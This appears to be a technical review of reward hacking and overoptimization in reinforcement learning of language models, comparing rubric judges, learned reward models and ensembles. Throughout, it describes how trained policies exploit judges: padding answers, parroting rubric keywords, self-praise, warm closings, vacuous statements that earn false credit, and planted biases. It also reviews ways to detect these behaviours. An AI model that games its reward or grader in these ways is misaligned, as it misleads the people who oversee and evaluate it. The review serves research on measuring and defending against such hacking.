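With λ = 0.1, the trained policy puts 63 percent of its probability on the tenth of responses the proxy ranks highest and less than 1 percent on the lower half. The table applies the formula to a correct proxy, one that reverses the order of the worse half of responses, and one that reverses the order of the better half.

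| λ | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate, correct order (%) | Worse half reversed (%) | Better half reversed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 66 | 63 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 81 | 79 | 63 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| 0.02 | 2.9 | 98 | 98 | 52 |

Reversing the reward's ranking of the worse half of responses soon stops affecting performance, but reversing its ranking of the better half makes performance rise and then fall, as is usual in overoptimization. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward can guide training well if it correctly orders the best responses, even if it misjudges most of the others.

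That conclusion depends on an assumption that excludes many hacks. The theorem assumes that the proxy score depends only on true quality and that the proxy ranks cover the same scale as the true ranks. If the proxy ranks the best tenth of responses correctly, they fill the top tenth of its ranking, so no worse response can appear there. A real reward model could order the excellent responses correctly and still score a padded, worthless one above all of them. A good reward therefore has to keep bad responses out of the top as well as distinguish excellent responses from good ones.

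### Learning from better responses without learning their style

The starting policy rarely writes excellent responses, so Zhang and colleagues collect them from stronger models. A reward model trained on these responses may learn stylistic details that are weak evidence of the quality of the policy's own responses. A rubric item such as "recommends urgent imaging", however, applies the same way to any model's response.

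In their method, GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone and gives each item a weight from 1 to 3. A pool of responses from strong models is then scored with the rubric. GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring responses and revises the rubric to distinguish between them. The scoring and revision steps then repeat with the revised rubric.

In one example, two responses correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind a girl's eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric included an item for urgent imaging, which only the first response recommended, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. But the second response explained how the infection had spread through the veins, and no item gave credit for that. The method looks for differences between good responses without checking that the one it favors is better.

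The team used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, on medical questions. GPT-4.1 compared the policy's responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a fully trained version of the same model. The team also used HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The learned reward models had 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 labeled their preference pairs.

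| Reward | Win rate (%) | HealthBench (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model, pairs from the starting policy | 26.8 | 30.4 |
| Reward model, pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4 | 28.0 |
| Reward model, both kinds of pairs | 30.7 | 30.3 |
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 21.7 | 30.0 |
| Rubric refined with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4 | 29.1 |
| Rubric refined with one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5 | 31.6 |
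| Rubric refined with four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4 | 33.5 |
| Rubric refined with four pairs from varied strong models | 34.4 | 35.1 |

The rubric written from the prompt alone had a lower win rate than all three reward models, so separate rules gave an advantage only after refinement. The refined rubrics also had more information, because the most successful version drew on 16 strong models while the reward models were trained on pairs from at most two. Zhang and colleagues note that other developers have trained reward models on up to 20 million samples, compared with roughly 5,000 to 10,000 pairs here.

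Refinement made the rubrics more accurate on pairs of strong responses. Counting ties as errors, the original rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on 40.3 percent of these pairs, and the rubrics refined with four Gemini pairs agreed on 49.2 percent. The rubrics refined with varied models agreed on only 47.9 percent but produced a better policy, so accuracy on strong responses can't fully explain policy quality.

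In longer runs on medical and financial questions, policies trained with the original rubrics, or with rubrics refined on a single pair, peaked early and then declined rapidly. When the rubrics were refined on four varied pairs, the decline came much later. The team published training curves only for rubrics and gave just the final scores for learned reward models. The experiment therefore shows that better rubrics delay overoptimization longer than worse ones, but not that rubrics delay it longer than a learned reward model does.

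### The same judge with and without rules

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on rewards from GPT-4o-mini, which either scored responses using a rubric or gave a plain rating from 1 to 10 without one. With the rubric, the policy's HealthBench score was up to 31 percent higher in relative terms, and its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, was up to 7 percent higher. These figures come from a version in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, so they aren't evidence for grading rule by rule.

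Another experiment helps separate the rubric's effect from the reference answer's. The team trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the judge saw besides the prompt and response | HealthBench (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A model-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9 |
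| A human-written rubric | 34.8 |

Giving the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a rubric written without one. Using the reference answer to write the rubric added about 4 points. In a related test, removing the rubric items for typical mistakes left the score unchanged at 37.2 percent. This is discouraging for rubrics as a defense against reward hacking, because these items are supposed to catch faults. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

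The benefit also varied between judges. A rubric raised the trained policy's score from 22.0 to 26.7 percent for a 7-billion-parameter judge, more than GPT-4o-mini achieved without a rubric, but made almost no difference for a 14-billion-parameter judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that policies learned to hack judges that didn't reason before scoring, and that giving these judges rubrics written by the gold-standard judge still didn't produce strong policies. Judges that reasoned produced much better policies.

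*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compares a 72-billion-parameter judge given a checklist with the same judge without one and with two learned reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and ArmoRM (8 billion). The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. InFoBench and FollowBench measure how well responses meet explicit constraints, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test responses to general requests.

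| Source of the preference labels | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge with a checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The checklist improved the judge on every benchmark, which is good evidence that it provides useful information. However, Skywork, a learned reward model, did best on both general benchmarks, and the checklist did best only on the two that consist of explicit constraints, so the paper's title is too broad.

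Tests of how well a reward picks the better of two responses show a similar split. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a Skywork reward model averaged 90.3 across three benchmarks, compared with 87.2 for the paper's rubric method. On one of them, the rubrics led by 17.8 points on precise instructions but trailed by 24.3 on safety. *OpenRubrics* (2026) reports that its rubric-based reward model beat strong reward models of the same size by 8.4 percent. But such scores predict training results poorly. The checklist judge was less accurate than Skywork on RewardBench, one such test, but training with it produced policies that followed constraints better.

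The checklist experiment was a weak test of overoptimization. The policy learned from pairs of responses written by its starting version, so it couldn't keep searching for new ways to exploit the judge's errors. Even so, in early trials it sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. To counter this, the team had every checklist also require a direct answer without off-topic material.

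### Training one score alongside several attributes

A multi-attribute reward model is a compromise between a single score and a rubric. It learns from ratings of fixed attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and predicts a score for each. These ratings are harder to collect than preference pairs, so multi-attribute models are often less accurate than ordinary reward models.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one network with two heads, one for a single preference score and one for attribute scores. The loss adds the squared error of the predicted attribute scores on rated responses to the usual Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs. Training on preference pairs improves the weak attribute head, and training on ratings helps the shared network represent differences in quality that a choice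 between two responses doesn't reveal.

The main experiments used 2-billion-parameter reward models and policies, with a separate 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. On prompts similar to the reward models' training data, optimizing against the ordinary reward model led to overoptimization. The gold score rose and then fell with PPO, and it fell with best-of-n as n increased to 405 (a KL divergence of 5 nats). With joint training, the gold score kept rising under both methods, both on these prompts and on prompts from a different source.

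Training the two reward models separately and averaging their scores was less reliable. On prompts from a different source, best-of-n sampling selected worse responses with this average than with the ordinary reward model alone, because the attribute scores were too inaccurate.

With joint training, the preference head alone worked about as well as the average of both heads. This counts against the idea that using a single score is itself the problem. A single score can resist overoptimization better if the network that produces it has learned from more detailed feedback.

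The team offers a theorem to explain this. If attribute ratings tend to rise with the preference score, a response with preference score s has an average attribute score of at least c·s − ε, where c and ε are constants that depend on the network and data. A high preference score therefore guarantees a minimum average attribute score, but the guarantee is useful only if ε is small.

The team also compared joint training with an ensemble of three reward models, but only on RewardBench. With about 400,000 preference pairs, the ensemble scored 71.0 and the jointly trained preference head 72.8. With 40,000 pairs, the scores were 65.2 and 71.0. The jointly trained model also learned from attribute ratings that the ensemble didn't have.

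### Hacked responses that fool learned scores

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a hacked one. For the 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, two attorneys prepared the questions and good responses with help from language models. GPT-5-mini then created each hacked response by introducing one flaw into the good one, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. Law students reviewed the results. The other pairs came from an existing benchmark.

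Eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters preferred the good response in 68 to 84 percent of test pairs. The largest did worse than one with 3 billion parameters. When the flaw was a missing caveat, accuracy ranged from 21 to 77 percent. With such different error rates, the models can't all have failed on the same pairs, so a varied ensemble might catch some of these hacks, though Liu and colleagues didn't test one.

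One method repairs a single reward model without retraining it, by editing the weights, w, that turn the network's final internal state, h, into a score. For each kind of hack, the method takes the response pairs that fooled the model and averages the change in h from the good response to the hacked one, which gives a direction associated with that hack. It then reduces or reverses the part of w that points in these directions. On the targeted hacks, this raised accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on average and worked better than fine-tuning on the same examples.

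The repair requires examples of each hack. Liu and colleagues didn't train a policy against the repaired models. They also didn't test a rubric judge, so the benchmark shows a weakness of learned scores but not that rules avoid it. A rubric would catch a missing caveat only if one of its items required that caveat.

### How fair are the comparisons?

A fair test of resistance to overoptimization would use equally capable graders and compare policies at the same KL divergence. It would also keep optimizing until quality fell, and measure quality with an evaluator not used in training. None of the comparisons between rules and a single score meets all these conditions.

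| Study | Grader using rules or attributes | Grader giving one score | Same KL divergence? | Continued until quality fell? | Evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Chasing the Tail* | GPT-4.1-mini | 8B reward model | Same penalty, but not necessarily the same divergence | Shown only for rubrics | GPT-4.1, which also wrote the rubrics and labeled the pairs; HealthBench |
| Gunjal and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Not matched | No | GPT-4o-mini; multiple-choice questions |
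| *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* | 72B judge | Same judge; 27B and 8B reward models | Not matched | No | Public benchmarks |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | 2B reward model with attributes | 2B reward model | In best-of-n | Yes, for the ordinary reward model | Separate 7B reward model |

The comparisons that keep the judge the same show that rules can help it train a better policy, but they don't show what happens under stronger optimization. Zhang, Liu and colleagues come closest to testing that, but their method doesn't use a rubric, because its attributes are the same for every prompt and the model learns to score them from ratings. Longer tests matter because rubric scores can rise while quality falls. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges who didn't see the rubric usually preferred the untrained policy.

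No published experiment appears to compare an ensemble, a weight-averaged reward model and a rubric at equal cost. Coste and colleagues, Ramé and colleagues and the rubric studies used different policies, data and single-score baselines, so we can't rank the three defenses by the size of their gains.

The comparison would change considerably if both methods used the same amount of computation, because the ensemble could be much larger than those in earlier experiments. Running a 72-billion-parameter judge once takes roughly as much computation as running ten 7-billion-parameter reward models. With 25 scores per item, grading the checklist study's dataset took 92 hours on eight high-end GPUs. Using five scores per item cut this to 40 hours, but gains on difficult constraints were less consistent.

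A larger ensemble might still gain little, since extra members don't remove errors they all share. A rubric could then outperform it simply because the rubric's judge is a stronger model. To rule this out, the experiment would also need to test the same judge without a rubric and train every policy until its quality fell.

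## How do policies exploit rule-based rewards?

A policy can raise its rubric score in two ways without improving. It can earn credit for rules its responses don't meet, or it can meet the rules while its responses get worse in ways no rule covers. A better judge helps only with the first problem.

### Grading errors and omissions

Suppose that the true quality of a response, Q, is the total weight of the rules it really meets plus the value, O, of everything that the rubric omits. O is negative if, for example, the response makes false claims that no rule checks. For each rule, let w be its weight, let s be 1 if the response really meets the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and let g be the judge's verdict, also 1 or 0. Then:

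true quality: Q = Σ w·s + O

rubric score: R = Σ w·g

difference: R − Q = Σ w·(g − s) − O

The term g − s is 1 when the grader gives credit for a rule the response doesn't satisfy, −1 when it denies credit for a rule the response does satisfy, and 0 when the verdict is correct. The rubric score therefore exceeds true quality by the weighted sum of these errors minus O, the value of everything the rubric omits. O also includes any discrepancy caused by giving a rule the wrong weight.

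Suppose a rubric has rules worth 5, 3 and 2 points. The untrained policy's response meets only the 5-point rule. After training, the response also meets the 2-point rule and gets false credit for the 3-point rule, but it now contains padding and false claims that lower its quality by 4 points.

| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Points for rules really met | 5 | 7 |
| Points from false credit | 0 | 3 |
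| Rubric score | 5 | 10 |
| Value of everything omitted | 0 | −4 |
| True quality | 5 | 3 |

The score doubles from 5 to 10 while the quality falls from 5 to 3. A perfect judge would remove the 3 points of false credit, but it would still score the trained policy's response higher, at 7 points to 5.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes two familiar tricks. Some policies parrot a rubric's keywords, for instance by announcing that they have ensured safety, which causes grading errors. Others pad their answers to seem complete, which exploits an omission in the rubric if no rule penalizes padding.

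Random grading errors mostly slow learning, as long as the judge still credits a rule more often when a response meets it than when it doesn't. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are much worse. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, draw this distinction from 58 studies, most about mathematics and code. In one, reversing the reward on 40 percent of the math problems lowered a model's final accuracy only from 75.9 to 72.0 percent, although another model collapsed when 30 percent were reversed. In another study, training with a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" led to 0.6 percent accuracy, compared with 85.6 percent with a sound checker.

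### Training with a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how grading errors develop during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

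A reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the responses with the same rubrics but didn't influence training. Any gap between the judge's score and the panel's therefore comes from the grading, not the rubric. The table compares the judges' verdicts on the untrained policy's responses with the panel's majority vote.

| Judge | False credit, medicine (% of verdicts) | False denial, medicine (%) | False credit, science (%) | False denial, science (%) |
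| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

Every 25 training steps, the team identified the rules the judge had newly credited since the last check and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credits rules worth 5, 3 and 2 points and the whole panel rejects only the 3-point rule, the share is 30 percent.

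With the weak judge, the share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed at 15 to 21 percent in medicine and 19 to 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters were just as prone to exploit the weak judge as the smaller policy. Their shares in medicine also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

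The starting value is as high as 39 percent because the untrained policy misses most rules. The judge therefore denies credit in most verdicts, and its false credits, though only 10 percent of all verdicts, make up a large share of the credits it gives.

The share may also have risen only because the policy had run out of rules it could really learn to meet, so most of the remaining new credits were false. Results on HealthBench, an outside test, suggest that quality suffered too. The medical policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4 to 29.3 percent by step 200, then fell to 27.7 percent by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 percent at step 350 and stayed close to that level.

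In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap with an 8-billion-parameter policy and the same weak judge. On the hardest HealthBench prompts, the weak judge's score climbed to 72 percent, while the score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Constant leniency in the weak judge couldn't explain this, because the two scores would then rise and fall together. Late in training, the responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

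Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against medical and science experts on a separate set of responses, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong judge about 80, and the weak judge 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The panel members were no more accurate than the strong judge by this measure, so some of the credits they rejected in that judge's runs may have been correct. The weak judge scored only about 4 to 6 points below the strong one but led to far more false credit in training, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary responses is a poor guide to how well it will withstand optimization.

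### Three kinds of false credit

The team also examined 53,447 cases in which the judge credited a rule and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 explained in one sentence why each of the judge's verdicts was wrong, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three types.

| Type of error | Share of cases (%) | What the judge does | Hypothetical example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial compound | 36.0 | Credits a rule with several parts when the response meets only some of them | The rule asks for a drug's dose and its side effects, and the response gives only the dose. |
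| Implicit as explicit | 34.6 | Credits something that the response never states | The rule asks for the reason to stop a drug, and the response only says to stop it. |
| Imprecise verification | 29.4 | Accepts a related topic or concept in place of the specific claim | The rule asks for the statement that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and the response says that pregnancy affects the blood. |

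The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect a general difficulty in checking rules rather than weaknesses specific to one model. However, GPT-5.4 wrote all the descriptions, and this may have made the two judges look more alike. Similar proportions also don't mean that both judges were wrong about the same responses, which is what would matter for an ensemble.

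Even the most capable judges make such errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples from research and coding tasks. One rule required similar tests in a program to share code. GPT-5.4 marked it as met because some tests did, but missed others that were still repetitive. Another rule restricted all information to 2019–2023, and Gemini 3.1 Pro marked it as met although the response broke it.

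### Credit for empty statements

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, study what they call vacuous credit, an extreme form of false credit in which the response contains nothing that the rule requires. In their example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule depends on the region. One rule requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response says only that guidelines differ between regions, without asking for the location or giving a schedule, but the judge still gives it credit for meeting the rule.

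Fan and Yoon tested how much credit depends on content by having GPT-5.5 make two edited versions of each of 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training. One version left out everything the rule required, and the other left out generic statements but kept the required content. The table shows the percentage of credits that remained after each edit.

| Judge | Required content removed | Generic statements removed |
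| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8 | 95.0 |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, removing the content the rule required caused a drop only 11 points larger than removing generic statements did. The newer judge depended more on the required content but still gave most of the credits after it was removed. The result depends on how thoroughly GPT-5.5 removed that content, and it doesn't show how often a policy writes such empty responses on its own.

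One false credit can make GRPO reinforce a response it should discourage. Suppose four responses to a prompt deserve rewards of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The first is below the mean of 0.5, so it gets an advantage of about −1.4. If the judge falsely credits the first response with satisfying a rule worth 0.3, its reward becomes 0.7 and the mean becomes 0.575. Its advantage is now about +1.5, the highest in the group, so the update makes the worst response more likely.

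Fan and Yoon also trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench, once with each judge. In both runs, the training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger models fell. With only one run per judge, chance may have affected the size of the decline.

### Which biases do policies find?

A judge can have many biases at once, which makes it hard to trace a policy's behavior to any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by planting a known bias. In their test environment, CHERRL, the training reward is

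clean rubric score + α·b

where b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments α was 0.5, half the full range of the clean score. Because CHERRL records both parts separately, it shows when the policy starts to pursue the bonus at the expense of the rubric.

The team planted four biases, one at a time: favored words, a warm closing tone, self-praise and a fixed three-part format. For each bias, they trained a 4-billion-parameter policy separately on two datasets, HealthBench and the instruction-following dataset VerInstruct. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs.

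| Dataset | Planted bias | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VerInstruct | Favored words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | Never | – |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Favored words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Format | Never | – |

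The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with successful responses during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It divides the odds of finding the feature in a successful response by the odds for an unsuccessful one. If 20 percent of successful responses and 10 percent of unsuccessful ones have the feature, the odds are 0.25 and about 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25.

On each dataset, the policy learned biases with higher ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces whole responses, so it also reinforces features that often appear in good ones. Self-praise was more common in poor responses, and the policy took more than 450 steps to learn it. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. It also implies that the biases a policy learns first are the hardest to notice, because they look like part of a good answer.

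Once the policy had found a bias, how quickly the feature spread depended on how easily the policy could produce it. When asked for each feature, the untrained policy produced the favored words every time, the tone and self-praise at least 95 percent of the time, and the format only 66 percent of the time. The format was the only feature that spread slowly. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made the policy start exploiting the format at step 262 instead of 316, but the format still took about 140 steps to spread from 20 to 30 percent of high-scoring responses.

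The hacked responses repeated words such as "empower", ended with invitations to "feel free" to ask more, or added a postscript praising the response. On HealthBench, training with the clean score alone raised the policy's result from 42.8 to 47.4. The policy that exploited favored words reached only 44.4, the one that exploited tone reached 43.2, and the one that exploited self-praise fell to 36.1. Hacking often did little damage to Arena-Hard scores, possibly because the language model judge gives higher scores to some of the same features.

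A planted bias is simpler than a natural one. The bonus was large, did not depend on any particular rule, and rewarded a single feature that the second judge could detect. The policy might also have exploited the remaining two biases in a longer run, since the features they rewarded were rare in responses to those prompts.

### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

To study omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues used the medical run with the strong judge, where grading errors were less common. The panel of models compared the final policy's responses to 500 prompts with the untrained policy's. The panel preferred the final policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when grading with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4 percent when judging without it.

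The models also rated the responses from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric:

| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training improved completeness and made everything else worse. Overall quality fell even more with the weak judge, by about 2.3 points in medicine. In science, it fell by about 1.7 points with the weak judge and 0.3 with the strong one. The strong judge therefore reduced the loss substantially but didn't eliminate it.

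The comparison without a rubric wasn't entirely neutral, because the models were instructed to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it favors the untrained policy's shorter answers. No people took part in the comparison, so it is unclear whether doctors or patients would share this preference.

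The effect was weaker on HealthBench. The average overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and when most of the panel agreed on a winner without seeing the rubric, the untrained policy won about 57 percent of the time. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effect to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But the policy had not trained on those rubrics, and the panel gave these ratings without seeing them, so the rubrics can't explain the smaller drop. The policy may have carried less of its new style over to these prompts. Its responses became 1.7 times as long on HealthBench, compared with 2.8 times on the original medical prompts.

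### Rules about what to include

The suspected cause is that the rubrics mostly reward adding things. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 rules from 500 prompts. Rules that require something to be present, such as a specific statement, a list of symptoms, advice to see a doctor or clear language, carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Rules against errors and other unwanted content carried 8.6 percent. This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric's author can list the facts that belong in an answer but not every way the answer could be wrong, bloated or misleading.

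During training, the weighted share of presence rules that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent. The largest increase was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. The share for rules against unwanted content fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The average response grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

The team then compared responses to the same prompt from different stages of training, so that differences in prompt difficulty wouldn't distort the result. Responses that met more presence rules tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). But the proportion of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to the number of presence rules met (−0.01). A simple explanation would be that the policy makes more claims to satisfy more rules, and some of the additional claims are wrong.

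However, these are correlations. Length, rule scores and errors all changed during training, and the team didn't train a policy on rubrics with a different balance to see whether the damage disappeared. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, changing how the same medical rules combined into a reward recovered part of the lost quality, so the balance of the rules can't be the only cause. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the rules against typical mistakes, their policy's score didn't change, so adding more such rules may not be enough.

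Not every gap in a rubric invites exploitation. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which incomplete rubrics worsened results only gradually, while reversing the rules lowered a score from 23.4 to 2.9. An omission is most dangerous when the policy can earn points by making the omitted quality worse, as it can with length. *RubricArmor* (2026) notes that existing remedies act during training and leave such defects in the rubric.

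### When should training stop?

The judge's score keeps rising, so it can't be used to decide when to stop training. A panel of frontier models gives a better signal but is expensive to run throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which requires only the policy and the rubrics.

At each check, the policy writes ten responses to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in its instructions. The team then calculates how probable the policy finds these same responses with the rubric and without it:

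Δ = average of [log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric]

If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, Δ is log(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22. As the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it, Δ moves toward zero. Apart from the adjustment for length, −Δ estimates the KL divergence between the policy's output distributions with and without the rubric.

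The measure works because a policy given the rubric already follows it well. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained policy 0.75 with the rubric in its instructions and 0.25 without it. Training with the weak judge never raised the policy's score without the rubric above 0.38, so the responses written with the rubric remain a good target throughout training.

Within each of the four runs, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, Δ peaked partway through training and then leveled off or fell. With the strong judge, it kept rising to the end. Δ always peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. For policies of three sizes trained in medicine with the weak judge, stopping at the peak of Δ lost at most 0.13 percent of the panel's reward, while following the judge's score to the end of training lost 0.45 to 1.81 percent. Stopping at the peak therefore made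 only a modest difference to this reward.

The gap also can't detect omissions, because its target consists of responses written to satisfy the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, Δ gave no reason to stop training early, although the panel members preferred the untrained policy on most prompts when judging without the rubric.

Wang and colleagues tested a different warning method, an agent that searches the training logs for suspicious changes in style. The agent sees the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores but not the planted bonus. By comparing responses from different stages of training, its best version detected all six cases of exploitation and estimated when they began to within 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that judged each sampled stage separately missed three of them. The planted features were easy to recognize once they had spread, so a policy that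 gradually becomes less accurate would be a harder test.

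## Do errors on separate rules occur together?

If a judge's mistakes on ten rules are independent, a response may get undeserved credit on one or two rules but rarely on most of them. If the mistakes occur together, the same responses get undeserved credit on many rules, and the rubric has the same weakness as an ensemble whose members share an error. Available measurements show some correlation between errors on separate rules, but they come from ordinary responses, not from responses by policies trained against the rubric.

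### Met together or misgraded together

The correlation between a judge's verdicts on two rules can't show whether its errors on them occur together. Suppose the judge marks 50 of 100 responses as meeting both rules and the other 50 as meeting neither. If every verdict is correct, there are no errors. If none of the 100 responses meets either rule, the judge has made 100 errors, two on each of the 50 responses it marked as meeting both. The verdicts, and therefore their correlation, are the same in both cases.

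Telling them apart requires the correct verdict for every rule on every response. Let s be the correct verdict on a rule (1 or 0), g the judge's verdict and e = g − s the judge's error. For two rules, the covariance of the verdicts has four parts:

cov(g₁, g₂) = cov(s₁, s₂) + cov(e₁, e₂) + cov(s₁, e₂) + cov(e₁, s₂)

The term cov(s₁, s₂) comes from responses that actually meet both rules or miss both, and it is harmless. The term cov(e₁, e₂) is the shared error. The mixed terms, cov(s₁, e₂) and cov(e₁, s₂), can arise when a judge gives false credit on one rule because the response deserves credit on the other.

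Most published correlations between rules are between their scores, which combine all four parts. For example, *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports an average correlation of about 0.60 between five rubric criteria, across 210 attempts at consulting tasks. Some of that correlation may reflect real differences in quality, because an agent that does careful work will tend to score well on all five. If the errors themselves had a correlation of 0.60, the five criteria would be equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

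Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, separated grading errors from answer quality by constructing the answers. Each of 210 short answers to science questions contains a random subset of ten required statements, so the correct verdicts are known. Zhu replaced about two thirds of the missing statements with decoys, which are sentences on the same subject that don't meet the rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers against ten-item checklists and returned usable verdicts for 180 of them.

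The judge got 4.7 percent of the verdicts wrong, nearly always by giving credit for a statement that was missing. The average correlation between errors on two rules was only 0.063, but the number of errors per answer had a variance of 0.72, higher than the 0.47 expected if errors were independent. Some rules were harder to grade than others, and allowing each rule its own error rate raises the expected variance to 0.59. The rest of the gap suggests that on some answers the judge tended to make several errors at once.

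None of this would have been visible from the judge's verdicts alone. KR-20, a standard coefficient that rises when the same answers tend to pass many rules, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. In simulations with the same error rate, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

Zhu's estimated correlation of 0.063 comes from one judge on a task that is easy because the answers repeat the required statements word for word. Each question also has its own checklist, so the correlation compares rules by their position in the list.

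### One judge for every rule

When one judge grades every rule, its overall impression of a response can influence each verdict. Psychologists call this the halo effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the concept to Thorndike's work in 1920 and describes a test for it in language models. The test adds a favorable or unfavorable description of one attribute and checks whether the model's rating of an unrelated attribute changes.

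*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) looked for halo in 12 language models that scored 977 Portuguese student essays on five competencies. The study fitted a statistical model of essay quality, judge severity and competency difficulty, then measured how strongly the unexplained parts of the five scores correlated. The average correlation was 0.26, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. If the unexplained parts were all grading errors, five scores with the average correlation would be equivalent to about 2.4 independent ones.

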